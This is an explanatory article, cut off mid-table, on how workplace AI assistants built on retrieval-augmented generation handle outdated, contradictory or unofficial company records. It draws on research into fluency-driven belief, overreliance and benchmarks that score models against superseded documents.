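# How AI assistants should signal source reliability when company records are outdated, contradictory or poor

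## How assistants answer from company records

Many companies give their staff an AI assistant that answers questions from the company's own documents. When an employee types a question, software searches the company's files, wikis, emails and chat messages for relevant passages, and a language model (a program trained to produce text) uses them to write a reply, usually with links to the source documents. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Company records are often out of date, contradictory or unofficial, but a fluent reply with a link looks much the same whichever kind of record it is based on.

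Microsoft 365 Copilot combines a language model with a customer's files, emails and meeting transcripts. Millions of people at more than a million companies use it every week. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study of such use, analysed about 5.5 million sessions of Copilot's chat tool. Between 82% and 89% of the chat use is for work. In February 2026, almost 60% of prompts asked for information or for help polishing text. About a third of the requests for information concerned the asker's own company, where bad records matter.

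### The hotel limit

Suppose a worker booking a trip asks the assistant for the hotel limit per night. The search returns three records:

- the 2026 travel policy, which sets the limit at 180;
- the 2023 travel policy, which the 2026 policy replaced, with a limit of 150;
- an undated chat message from a colleague: "pretty sure it's 200 now".

The 2023 policy is a *superseded document*, a record that was official until a later one replaced it. Together the records create a *source conflict*, in which retrieved documents give different answers to the same question. The worker should almost certainly go by 180, though the three records don't rule out that the colleague has heard of a change nobody has written up yet. Someone who knew the company could resolve this quickly, but an assistant has to rely on whatever information about each record still accompanies the text when it reaches the model.

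### From document to answer

A policy manual is too long to search usefully as a single block, so the software first cuts every document into passages, often called chunks. A typical chunk is a few hundred tokens long, a token being a word or a piece of one. Much of the information about a passage's source is lost at this step. The year of the 2023 policy is probably on its cover, while the line about hotels is on page nine. After the cut, the hotel passage reads "Hotels: up to 150 per night", with no year, issuing department or version number. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that chunking typically discards the author, the date and the section structure. In chat, a reply like "pretty sure it's 200 now" is unclear without the question above it and a timestamp to show when "now" was.

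Next comes the index. A keyword index records which words occur in which passage. A vector index works by meaning: an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a question's vector $q$ and a passage's vector $p$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|},$$

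which is 1 when the two point the same way. If the text of a passage has no date in it, neither does the vector. A system can keep the date, owner and version in separate fields beside the vector (metadata), but somebody or something has to fill those fields in, and keep them right.

When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too and looks for the nearest passages. Two versions of one policy have nearly the same text, so they get nearly the same score. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a programming library. When asked about a setting in version 2.0, a standard system ranked the 2.0 page last of seven. The pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 ranked highest because they describe the setting, which version 2.0 does not have.

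Metadata helps with this. In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on the annual reports of US technology companies, which reuse much of their wording from year to year. With plain passages, the top five results included one that supported the right answer for a third of general questions. Adding fields such as company, section and reporting period to each passage's vector raised that to 63% with the same embedding model. A hard filter can help more. When Stuhlmann and colleagues had their system work out which version a question concerned and search only that one, accuracy on software questions rose from about 40% to about 85%. But the hotel question names no year, so a filter helps the worker only if the system takes "the hotel limit" to mean the limit in force today and has some record of which document sets it.

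Keyword search does surprisingly well on company documents. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built an artificial company with some 500,000 documents and found that keyword search retrieved 68% of the documents needed to answer their questions, compared with 46% for vector search. One likely reason is that embedding models are trained on public text, which contains few of a company's codenames and acronyms. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), many internal systems therefore combine the two methods and then reorder the results. These steps don't distinguish a 2023 policy from its 2026 version, because the two share vocabulary and meaning.

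The system then ranks the passages it has found by relevance and keeps the top few. All three hotel records are relevant, but the worker needs to know their *source reliability*, meaning how far a reader can trust a document on the question asked, given its status, date, author and record. The cut-off can also leave out needed facts. Banerjee and colleagues used questions that each needed two to four facts from separate news articles. The top ten passages held at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. In a company, the system might keep the hotel limit but drop the page of exceptions for expensive cities because it ranked just below the cut-off.

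Software then uses a template to combine the surviving passages with the question and some instructions in the model's input. Information the template leaves out doesn't reach the model, even if it is in the database. In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues added each document's title to its passages for the search, but not in the input of the model that wrote the answers. The share of questions with all the needed evidence in the top ten results rose from 43.5% to 61%. In another experiment, they put each document's title and abstract back around its passages in the model's input, with dots to mark missing text. This improved the answers of four out of five models, though on a small set of 38 questions.

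The model writes the reply from this material, and possibly from what it learned in training. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) separates *correctness* from *groundedness* because an answer can be true and still have no basis in the documents it cites. The model can also easily drop hedges at this stage, turning "Pretty sure it's 200 now" into "The hotel limit is 200 per night."

Last, the model attaches citations, as its instructions require. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a workplace assistant that did this when answering from wikis, policy manuals and product documentation, in a one-month pilot with 55 users. The reader typically gets a title and a link, so if both policies are titled "Travel and Expenses", the links look alike.

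Newer assistants often search several times, opening files between searches. The agent that Sun and colleagues tested retrieved two irrelevant documents per question, compared with nine for the simpler methods, but it could take up to ten minutes. Repeated searching makes the assistant more likely to find both travel policies, but it still has to choose between them.

### What is wrong with the records

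Companies seldom open their files to outsiders, so this example is from a public body. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the policies of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which has 170 medical centres. GAO's *Veterans Health Care* (2017) found that almost 60% of 788 national policy documents were outdated in October 2015.

Under VHA's rules, a policy past its recertification date stays in force until someone rescinds or replaces it, and most of the local offices that GAO interviewed kept following such policies. An assistant that distrusted documents because they were old would have steered staff away from rules they still had to follow. An assistant that favored the newest file could make the opposite mistake by relying on a draft of next year's travel policy, which would not be in force.

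VHA's unofficial records were worse. Formal policy reviews took 317 days on average in fiscal year 2016, so offices issued policy by memo instead. Nobody outside the issuing office had to vet a memo, and memos had no recertification date. Some local staff complained that related memos contradicted one another. One medical centre could not send radiation patients to the outside provider it wanted because nobody had rescinded a memo that was more than a year old. GAO could not establish how many memos existed because VHA did not store them centrally. The audit is nine years old and covers one agency, but slow official channels and quick unofficial ones also exist in other kinds of organisation.

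Assistants are also more likely to draw on unofficial records because there are more of them. Sun and colleagues created an artificial company and tried to give it a realistic mix of documents. Chat messages and emails make up nearly four fifths of the total, and wiki pages about one in a hundred. The researchers also planted misfiled documents and near-duplicates with a fact or two changed.

Official policy can also contain contradictions. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) searched the roughly 84 policy documents of one US police department for sections that contradict each other. One section requires a two-hour refresher course every year, while another requires four hours. The documents also contained duplicates, such as the same sentence about notifying a commander in two units' procedures. Duplicates can become contradictions if someone edits only one copy.

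Such conflicts are hard to find by similarity, because two rules can conflict without sharing any wording. In the police library, one rule forbids narcotics officers to wear uniform off duty, and another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither rule is among the twenty passages most similar to the other, so an assistant could well retrieve one and cite it accurately without mentioning the other. *GVD* (2026), on managing document repositories, notes that software can also fail to recognise two files as versions of the same guideline, because a revision may add, drop or rephrase rules.

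Company records also contain ordinary mistakes. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) lists data-entry slips and scanning errors among the faults that build up in a document collection without an attacker. A misread digit can turn 180 into 130 and leave the passage reading as smoothly as before. Other records have nobody responsible for them. In November 2026 Microsoft described SharePoint, its document store, as the most-cited content source in Copilot, and offered administrators a tool that lists inactive, outdated and ownerless sites. Some of the information a worker needs was never written down, or is in a system the assistant does not search.

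### Five questions about a cited answer

A reader who gets an answer with a link under it can ask five things:

1. **Existence.** Does the cited document exist?
2. **Support.** Does the cited passage contain the claim made in the answer?
3. **Currency.** Is the document still in force?
4. **Authority.** Did it come from someone entitled to settle the matter?
5. **Completeness.** Did the assistant miss a better document?

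The second property is called *citation support*. It doesn't depend on whether the cited passage is true, so an answer that accurately repeats a false passage has full citation support. Three possible replies to the hotel question compare as follows.

| | "180", citing the 2026 policy | "150", citing the 2023 policy | "200", citing the chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | yes | yes | yes |
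| Support | yes | yes | partly; the colleague was only "pretty sure" |
| Currency | yes | no | unknown |
| Authority | yes | not any more | no |
| Completeness | no better document known | missed the 2026 policy | missed the 2026 policy |

An ordinary citation lets a worker check that the cited document exists and that it supports the assistant's answer. If the answer gives a number, for example, the worker can open the document and find the number there. Both checks require only the answer and that one document.

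Currency, authority and completeness depend on the rest of the collection, or on the organisation behind it. The 2023 policy looks the same after it is replaced as it did when it was binding, unless somebody marks it as withdrawn. VHA records this kind of information in a separate list of its *Directives*, which has columns for the issue date, the date due for recertification and any rescinded policy. A passage extracted from a directive does not include those columns. Authority is also hard to check, because the page that sets a hotel limit seldom shows who may set it. Links cannot show that an answer is complete, because they lead only to documents the assistant found.

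A careful reader can still learn something about a source's reliability from a bare link. The link may show that the source is a chat thread rather than a policy, or that its title includes "2023" and it may be out of date. These details are part of a statement's *provenance*, meaning the document, passage, author, date and official status behind it. An ordinary citation identifies the document and sometimes the passage, but it shows the author, date and official status only if the link or title happens to include them.

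The danger is *overreliance*, which means accepting an answer that is wrong or badly sourced. The worker who books a room at 200 based on the chat message has over-relied even if the colleague turns out to be right, because the message was not a good enough reason to book. Workers could avoid overreliance by never believing the assistant, but they would then have to look everything up by hand. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting sound answers and rejecting or checking unsound ones. To do this, the worker has to be able to distinguish the reply of 180 from the reply of 150 when both are worded with the same confidence and include a working link.

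## Why well-written answers are believed

A worker who reads "The hotel limit is 150 per night" and doesn't open the link has little to judge except the sentence itself, which is easier to believe because it is short and clear. According to Schwarz (2023), people are more likely to accept a statement as true when it is easy to process, even if the ease has nothing to do with the facts. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*.

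### Experiments on ease and belief

The research began with repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate their confidence in 60 plausible claims about subjects such as politics and sport. Few college students would have known which were true. The participants returned for two more sessions at two-week intervals, and some of the claims were repeated. Ratings rose for the repeated claims, including the false ones, and stayed the same for the others.

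Repetition might work through memory as well as ease of reading, so Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied only ease of reading. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in fainter colours such as yellow. Students judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones true at chance level. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

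Repeating a statement has a larger effect on whether people believe it. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies and found that truth ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second rating. Repeated statements also scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, updated this work with 182 studies and 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for this. With an effect of that size, if ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated higher than a new one about 60% of the time.

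That advantage is modest, and it was even smaller for news headlines, at 0.17. What a text says usually matters more. Across 67 articles, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) found that people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. Ease probably matters most when readers have little other information to judge by, as often happens when someone asks an assistant about a rule they don't know.

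Knowing the relevant facts does not fully protect people, though. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition raised belief even among those who knew them. They also found that repeating the gist of a statement worked about as well as repeating its exact words. A worker who has booked hotels at 150 for three years has seen that number many times, so an answer that repeats it may well feel right. This is an inference from experiments that mostly used trivia, but it suggests that people believe superseded rules more easily than their replacements.

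### When ease is a sensible cue

Relying on ease isn't necessarily foolish. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, use Bayes' theorem to ask whether it is justified, on the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The theorem can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{fluent})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})}$$

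How easily a statement reads helps a reader judge whether it is true only if true statements read easily more often than false ones. Suppose three quarters of the statements a reader meets are true, which is odds of 3 to 1. If 80% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones read easily, the odds that an easy statement is true double to 6 to 1, or about 86%. If every statement reads easily, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

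People seem to learn from experience how much to trust a statement because it is easy to process. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that they rely on this ease to the extent that it has gone along with truth in their experience. Ye and colleagues note that people who have come to associate ease with falsehood can instead find easily processed statements less believable.

Readers still tend to trust polished prose, although language models have made it a weaker sign of reliability. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that polish used to be an imperfect sign of competence because it took education and editing. Language models can now produce it with very little effort. Within a company, official policies and chat messages used to look different, so a colleague would treat "pretty sure it's 200 now" as a guess. An assistant that drops the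 hedge and tidies the wording removes the signs that the message was weak evidence.

If Unkelbach is right, readers could unlearn the habit of believing well-written answers once good writing was no longer a sign of accuracy. But they would need to find out which answers were wrong, and a worker who books at the wrong rate may hear about it weeks later or never.

### Tests on machine-written text

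Machine translation had this problem before chatbots did. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports a pilot with 89 people in which average trust in a translation system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after one garbled translation. A fluent translation with the wrong meaning had no reliable effect on trust, even though participants then saw a correct human translation. The pilot used only one example of each kind and didn't check whether people noticed that the fluent and human translations differed in meaning.

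Zhang and colleagues asked 81 participants to rate three short texts, one each on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were accurate, and others were fabricated but written in the same scholarly tone. One fabricated text credited silk to an emperor of the "Hua Dynasty", which never existed. Each participant saw one text with no signal, one under a "Made with AI" banner and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had support.

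| Signal | Fabricated text | True text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a signal, readers rated the fabrications slightly higher than the true text, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One participant said they judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

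The design makes the first two rows hard to interpret. Without a signal, the only true text was about quantum computing, and the fabrications were about silk and matcha. Under the banner, the topics were reversed. If people find any text about quantum computing harder to believe, that could hide a real ability to spot fabrications in the first row and exaggerate the banner's effect in the second. This doesn't explain the panel's effect, because one of the true texts beside the panel was about quantum computing and true texts still scored 8.08.

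The panel was also always right, because the researchers set it by hand. They separately tested the formula meant to drive it on 200 AI answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the formula would score the right one higher about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. So the experiment shows that readers will follow a clear signal about evidence, but it didn't test what they do when the signal is wrong, as it often would be if a company ran the panel with this formula.

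A text's confidence can also change before a reader sees it. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) describes an experiment in which copies of a language model passed on a text for 100 steps. Each copy was told to share the important parts with the next, and a last copy wrote the result up for a human. The researchers tracked 26 details in a 195-word news story about library renovations. About nine survived on average, and the city's name always did. Hedged phrases had a half-life of one step. A workplace assistant may rewrite a passage only once or twice, so these early losses are more relevant to it than the state of the text after step 100.

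About 200 people per study then read either the original texts or the relayed ones. Two of the originals were about artificial sweeteners, one full of hedges and the other very assertive. Relaying raised the hedged text's credibility from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale. It also raised the assertive text's credibility, from 3.42 to 4.31, even though the model had toned that text down, so lost hedges can't fully explain the effect. Readers seem to like a moderately confident tone, and the model moved both texts towards it regardless of the evidence about sweeteners.

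Readers of the relayed library story answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original, and only 1% could identify the councilman who had opposed the project. But they did rate the relayed story as less informative. The more credible texts about sweeteners didn't make readers keener to use sweeteners, so credibility ratings may overstate what people will do.

One possible remedy is to show readers the original text. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*. They showed 306 people English passages beside the output of a mock tool that supposedly translated them into Chinese and back. Some participants read simple stories, and others read passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* with sentences averaging 72 words. The supposed translation was either an easy-to-read ChatGPT paraphrase or a version that a researcher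 had revised to restore what the paraphrase left out.

For the simple stories, people rated the faithful version higher, at 5.85 out of 7 compared with 5.27. For the *Meditations*, they rated the two versions almost the same, at 5.23 and 5.21, although the faithful one shared far more of its vocabulary with the original. The more likely explanation is that people couldn't tell what the paraphrase had lost because the original was too hard to follow. If they had simply preferred ease to accuracy, they would have rated the paraphrase higher on these hard passages. The study is not enough to settle this, because it used only two texts of each kind, asked a single question about overall quality, and collected the ratings of the two versions in different periods. Still, this is a reason to doubt that a link to a dense policy will help every worker who opens it.

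### What a check is worth

Even a reader who could follow the policy has to decide whether to open it. Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $p$ the chance that the answer is wrong. If a check always catches the error, it pays when

$$pL>c,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose that checking an answer takes 3 minutes and an error wastes 60. Checking saves time only if more than 5% of answers are wrong. If an assistant is wrong 4% of the time, skipping the check wastes an average of 2.4 minutes per answer, less than the 3 minutes a check takes. A sensible worker therefore checks nothing and accepts every wrong answer. This kind of overreliance doesn't require carelessness, and urging people to be careful won't remove it, because on these numbers checking everything wastes time.

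Now suppose the assistant flags 10% of its answers, and 22% of the flagged answers are wrong. In 100 answers, the 10 flagged ones contain on average 2.2 of the 4 errors. The other 1.8 errors are spread over 90 answers, an error rate of 2%. At these rates, only the flagged answers are worth checking.

| Per 100 answers | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 240 | 240 |
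| Check everything | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Check flagged answers only | 30 | 108 | 138 |

The flag misses almost half the errors, and most of the answers it marks are correct. It still saves 102 minutes because it separates the answers into a group with an error rate above the 5% line and a group below it. A notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes, or a "Made with AI" banner in a tool where AI writes everything, leaves every answer with the same 4% chance of being wrong.

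Research on repetition supports the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues found no detectable benefit from general warnings that some statements might be false. Cues that marked particular statements as false worked better. When the cue was the reliability of the source, people believed repeated statements less than new ones. This result rests on only 16 measurements, and plain "false" labels had no reliable effect in an even smaller set.

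Workers decide whether to check an answer based on how often they think the assistant is wrong, and good writing can make them underestimate this. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time but writes so well that its users assume 3%, they will skip checks that would have been worth making. The worker may also not bear all the consequences of an error. If a wrong booking takes up 10 minutes of the worker's time and 50 of the finance department's, checking is worth the worker's own time only when an answer has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, and even the flagged answers fall below that.

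The calculation also assumes that a check catches the error. When the answer is "150" and the link leads to the 2023 policy, the worker opens it, finds 150 and is reassured. If checks catch only a share $s$ of errors, the threshold rises to $c/(sL)$. It is 10% if checks catch half of errors, and for superseded documents that nobody has marked as withdrawn, $s$ may be close to zero. A useful signal therefore has to show the worker what to look for, such as a newer version. It can also shorten the check. If a link to the policy in force cut the check to 30 seconds and the check still caught every error, the threshold would drop below 1%. Checking all 100 answers would then take 50 minutes, much less than the 138 minutes given for the flag in the table.

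### What an unmarked answer implies

Flagging some answers also affects how much people believe the unflagged ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed people news headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in those headlines. But people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than did a comparison group that saw no warnings, apparently because they took a missing warning as a sign that the headline had passed a check. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clearer that an unmarked headline might be unchecked.

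Some extra trust in unflagged answers is reasonable, since their error rate in the example above is 2% rather than 4%. But it is a mistake to take "no flag" to mean "checked". Suppose the software flags any document whose status field reads "withdrawn", and nobody filled in that field for the 2023 travel policy. The answer of 150 then has no flag, so it looks safer than it did before the company introduced flags. When an error would waste 300 minutes, checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 1%, so an unflagged answer is still worth checking, though the missing flag may discourage readers from doing so.

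Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may take "unverified" to mean "untrue". Their formula scored answers about recent events lower on average than answers about settled knowledge, and they note that genuine news may not yet have many sources. A company policy has the same problem on the day it comes out. No other page mentions the 2026 hotel limit yet, while years of emails and expense guides repeat the old limit of 150, so a signal that counted supporting documents would favour the old limit.

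## Benchmarks with outdated and contradictory documents

Readers find it hard to spot a bad source from the answer alone. The model that writes the answer has a better chance, because it receives several passages at once and one may show that another is out of date. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for marking the answers, measure how well models use this advantage. Researchers put an outdated or false document among the passages and check which version of the fact the model reports.

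Benchmark results vary widely. In one test of company policies, commercial models, mostly from 2026, answered correctly about 90% of the time. In another test, which withheld the documents' recorded dates, small models scored below 20%. Differences in the models and in the clues the documents contained explain some of this gap. Scoring rules also matter, because some tests give no credit to an answer that warns the user about a conflict.

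### The effect of one outdated passage

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find sentences whose facts had changed, then had a language model write a question about each one. This produced 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. They tested three models from 2024 on 10,000 of these questions. The prompt gave the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told the model to prefer the most current information.

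Every model received one passage with the current answer. In the comparison below, each also received either two irrelevant passages or one irrelevant and one outdated passage. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
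|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model said it was unsure. Passages that give an outdated answer are much more damaging than irrelevant ones. With six irrelevant passages instead of two, the largest model still answered 92.6% of questions correctly.

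The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. When the input held only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B was right 90% of the time with the newer one first and 75% with it last. Qwen was right 42% of the time with the newer one first and 70% with it last. A company that tunes the order for one model could therefore make its assistant less accurate by switching to another.

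Filtering documents by date before they reach the model can also remove correct ones. With a search engine that ignored dates, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When Ouyang and colleagues made the engine rank older documents lower, those figures fell to 50% and 70%.

The models were also tested on whether they could recognise which passage was current and which was outdated. When Llama 70B recognised both correctly, it answered 93% of questions correctly, compared with 25% when it got both wrong. When it recognised only the outdated passage, it still answered 36% of questions incorrectly.

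### Newer models and company policies

These models are more than two years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The test uses 80 invented company policies on subjects such as returns, leave and IT. Each policy has a current document, a superseded one and a question worded three ways, for a total of 240 questions.

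Shams then introduced faults one at a time. In the conflict condition, the search ranked the right policy first for only 51% of questions, compared with 90% when there were no faults. The models' success rate barely changed, at about 90%, so they evidently did more than copy the top result.

This is encouraging, but the choice may have been easy. A version of the test that used no language model also scored 90% with conflicting evidence. But when Shams corrupted the documents' metadata, that version fell to 55% while the models stayed at 90%, presumably because they found clues in the text itself.

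Metadata was important for the search, though. When Shams switched off the step that ranks documents by status and year, the right policy came first for 48% of questions instead of 90%, which is about what picking at random between two versions with nearly the same text would give.

The stale-index fault is closer to the worst case for the worker booking a hotel, because the search can find only superseded policies. Every model scored zero here, which was inevitable because the marking rules required the current document. It is more useful to know that the models passed on the old rule with a valid citation in 24 of 4,320 answers, or 0.6%. Such errors were rare, although Shams's abstract calls them substantial. In the example Shams gives, the right answer is 45 days and the system answers "unknown". That would frustrate a worker but wouldn't mislead them, yet it is marked as a failure.

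The models did much worse when they received text from the wrong user session. They gave a wrong answer, such as 30 days instead of 45, with a valid citation 78% of the time. This is probably because the superseded policies carried some sign of their status, while the text from the wrong session looked valid. If so, a 2023 travel policy that nobody has marked as withdrawn is more like the wrong-session text, and the 0.6% error rate would not apply to it.

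Software can also check the evidence before the model answers. Shams tested this with one model on eight questions under nine conditions, for a total of 72 cases. The checks raised the number of cases the system handled safely from 36 to all 72. Handling a case safely meant answering correctly or, where the evidence was unfit, declining to answer. The test was very small, and Shams designed the checks for exactly the faults being tested, so it shows that such controls can work in principle but not how well they would work on a company's own records.

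Sun and colleagues also tested a recent model, GPT-5.4, on the records of an artificial company they built. Of their 500 questions, 20 concern conflicting information. These draw on near-duplicate documents that they planted, such as a chat thread that updates a figure from a customer record. The assistant has to work out which document supersedes the other, and the marking rules include statements designed to catch answers that report only the old fact.

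| Search method | Conflict questions answered correctly | Needed documents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 18 of 20 | 82.5% |
| Agent that searches repeatedly | 16 of 20 | 72.5% |
| Vector search | 12 of 20 | 55% |

GPT-5.4 wrote all the answers, so the differences come from the search. Accuracy rises with the share of needed documents found, which suggests that the model usually resolved a conflict when it had documents from both sides and failed when it had only one side. With only 20 questions, a score of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. GPT-5.4 also graded its own answers.

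### Documents without dates

Both of these tests gave models some basis for preferring one version. DRQA, a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow and the University of British Columbia, removes most of that basis. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built it from 568 invented facts about fictional companies, such as an 8% cut in food waste at a retailer called Lee's Market. Models can't know these facts from training, and every model scored 0% without documents.

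Each question comes with four kinds of document:

- **Correct:** a report, email or chat that contains the right answer, with a recorded date one week to three months before the researchers generated the data.
- **Misinformation:** a document with a plausible wrong answer and mild hedges, such as "last I heard" in a chat or "preliminary findings" in a report.
- **Outdated:** a document six months to three years old with an answer that was right at the time. Its author writes in the present tense, and nothing labels it as old.
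- **Irrelevant:** a document on a related subject that doesn't answer the question.

A set of five documents has one correct, one false, one outdated and two irrelevant. A set of ten has one correct, two false, two outdated and five irrelevant. The researchers withheld the recorded dates and file formats from the models. They tested two small models from 2026, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the older Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters. The table compares ordinary answering with DCCD, the method they propose.

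| Model | Five documents, ordinary | Five documents, DCCD | Ten documents, ordinary | Ten documents, DCCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

These scores are strangely low. Three documents in a set of five offer an answer, so a model that picked one of the three at random and repeated its answer in full would be right a third of the time. The scores are low partly because another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judges only the first sentence of each answer and marks it wrong unless it commits to the right value. One question asks how an employee responded to a simulated phishing attack. With ordinary answering, Qwen3.5-2B began by saying that the documents disagreed about the date of the incident, and got no credit. Li and colleagues publish only the share of right answers,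 so it's unclear how often a model repeated an outdated figure and how often it reported a conflict or gave no answer. They also didn't check the judge against human markers.

Withholding the recorded dates still left dates in email headers and chat timestamps. In the sets of ten, at least 786 of the 1,136 outdated documents state their own date, but none of the 568 correct ones do. A model looking for the most recent dated document would therefore choose a wrong one. But the questions often name a period, and the researchers told the model that invented the outdated answers to use a different period. A figure for the first quarter of 2023 doesn't answer a question about the second quarter of 2024, so a close reader could reject it. The hotel question names no year, so a reader can't rule out outdated answers this way.

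### How DCCD chooses between documents

DCCD stands for dual-confidence contrastive decoding. It changes how a model picks each word and needs no further training. A language model writes one token at a time. For each possible next token it computes a score, called a logit, and in the simplest method it takes the token with the highest score. DCCD adjusts those scores as follows:

1. Before it writes anything, the model reads each document $i$ separately and answers yes or no: does this document contain enough information to answer the question? The probability of "yes", as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" together, is the document's first confidence score, $q_i$.
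2. For each token $t$, the model computes the next-token scores several times, once with all the documents together and once with each document alone.
3. For each single document, the software measures how far the scores favour a few candidates among the top ten. This is the second confidence score, $c_{i,t}$, which is high when the document points clearly to one next token.
4. The software adds the two scores, $s_{i,t}=q_i+c_{i,t}$, and finds the documents with the highest and lowest totals.
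5. It starts from the scores based on all the documents, adds the scores from the highest-ranked document and subtracts those from the lowest-ranked one:

$$z_t=z_t^{\text{all}}+\epsilon_t\left(z_t^{\text{high}}-z_t^{\text{low}}\right)$$

Here $z$ stands for the next-token scores, and $\epsilon_t$ is the gap between the two documents' totals, capped at 1. The winning document therefore has more influence when the gap is larger.

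Suppose the assistant has written "The hotel limit is" and must choose between 150 and 180, each a single token. With all the documents, 150 scores 5.0 and 180 scores 4.8. With only the top-ranked document, the 2026 policy, 150 scores 2 and 180 scores 6. With only the bottom-ranked document, a page about parking, both score 3. If $\epsilon_t$ is 0.8, the score for 150 becomes $5.0+0.8\times(2-3)=4.2$ and the score for 180 becomes $4.8+0.8\times(6-3)=7.2$, so the assistant writes 180.

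The method would boost the 2023 policy just as strongly if that policy ranked first, and little in the method prevents this. The 2023 policy contains enough information to answer "What is the hotel limit?" and clearly gives one number. Neither confidence score measures whether a document is still in force. DCCD probably helps most by reducing the influence of irrelevant documents and, when a question names a period, of documents about other periods.

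In Li and colleagues' comparisons, most of the benefit came from asking whether each document can answer the question, which is also the simplest part of the method. With that yes-or-no question alone, Qwen3.5-2B scored 16.9% on sets of five, slightly better than with the full method. With the token scores alone, it scored 10.4%, below ordinary answering. Some of the benefit may also come from making the model commit to an answer. In the phishing example, DCCD was the only one of six methods whose answer didn't open with a discrepancy, and the only one to get credit.

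The full method took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary answering with five documents, and up to 2.5 times as long with ten. It also needs direct access to the model's scores, so a company would generally have to run the model itself. On ordinary question sets, where the documents rarely conflict, the gains were often below one percentage point.

### What a good answer does with a conflict

In DRQA, "the documents disagree" counts as a failure because each question has one right answer. For some questions, though, reporting the disagreement is the best answer available. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response depends on why the documents differ. They collected 458 questions at Google, each with about nine real web search results. Two trained annotators sorted each case into one of five types, including "no conflict", and a third reviewed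 the result.

| Type | How the documents relate | What a good answer does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | They give the same answer, perhaps in different detail | Gives it plainly, without doubts or alternatives | 161 |
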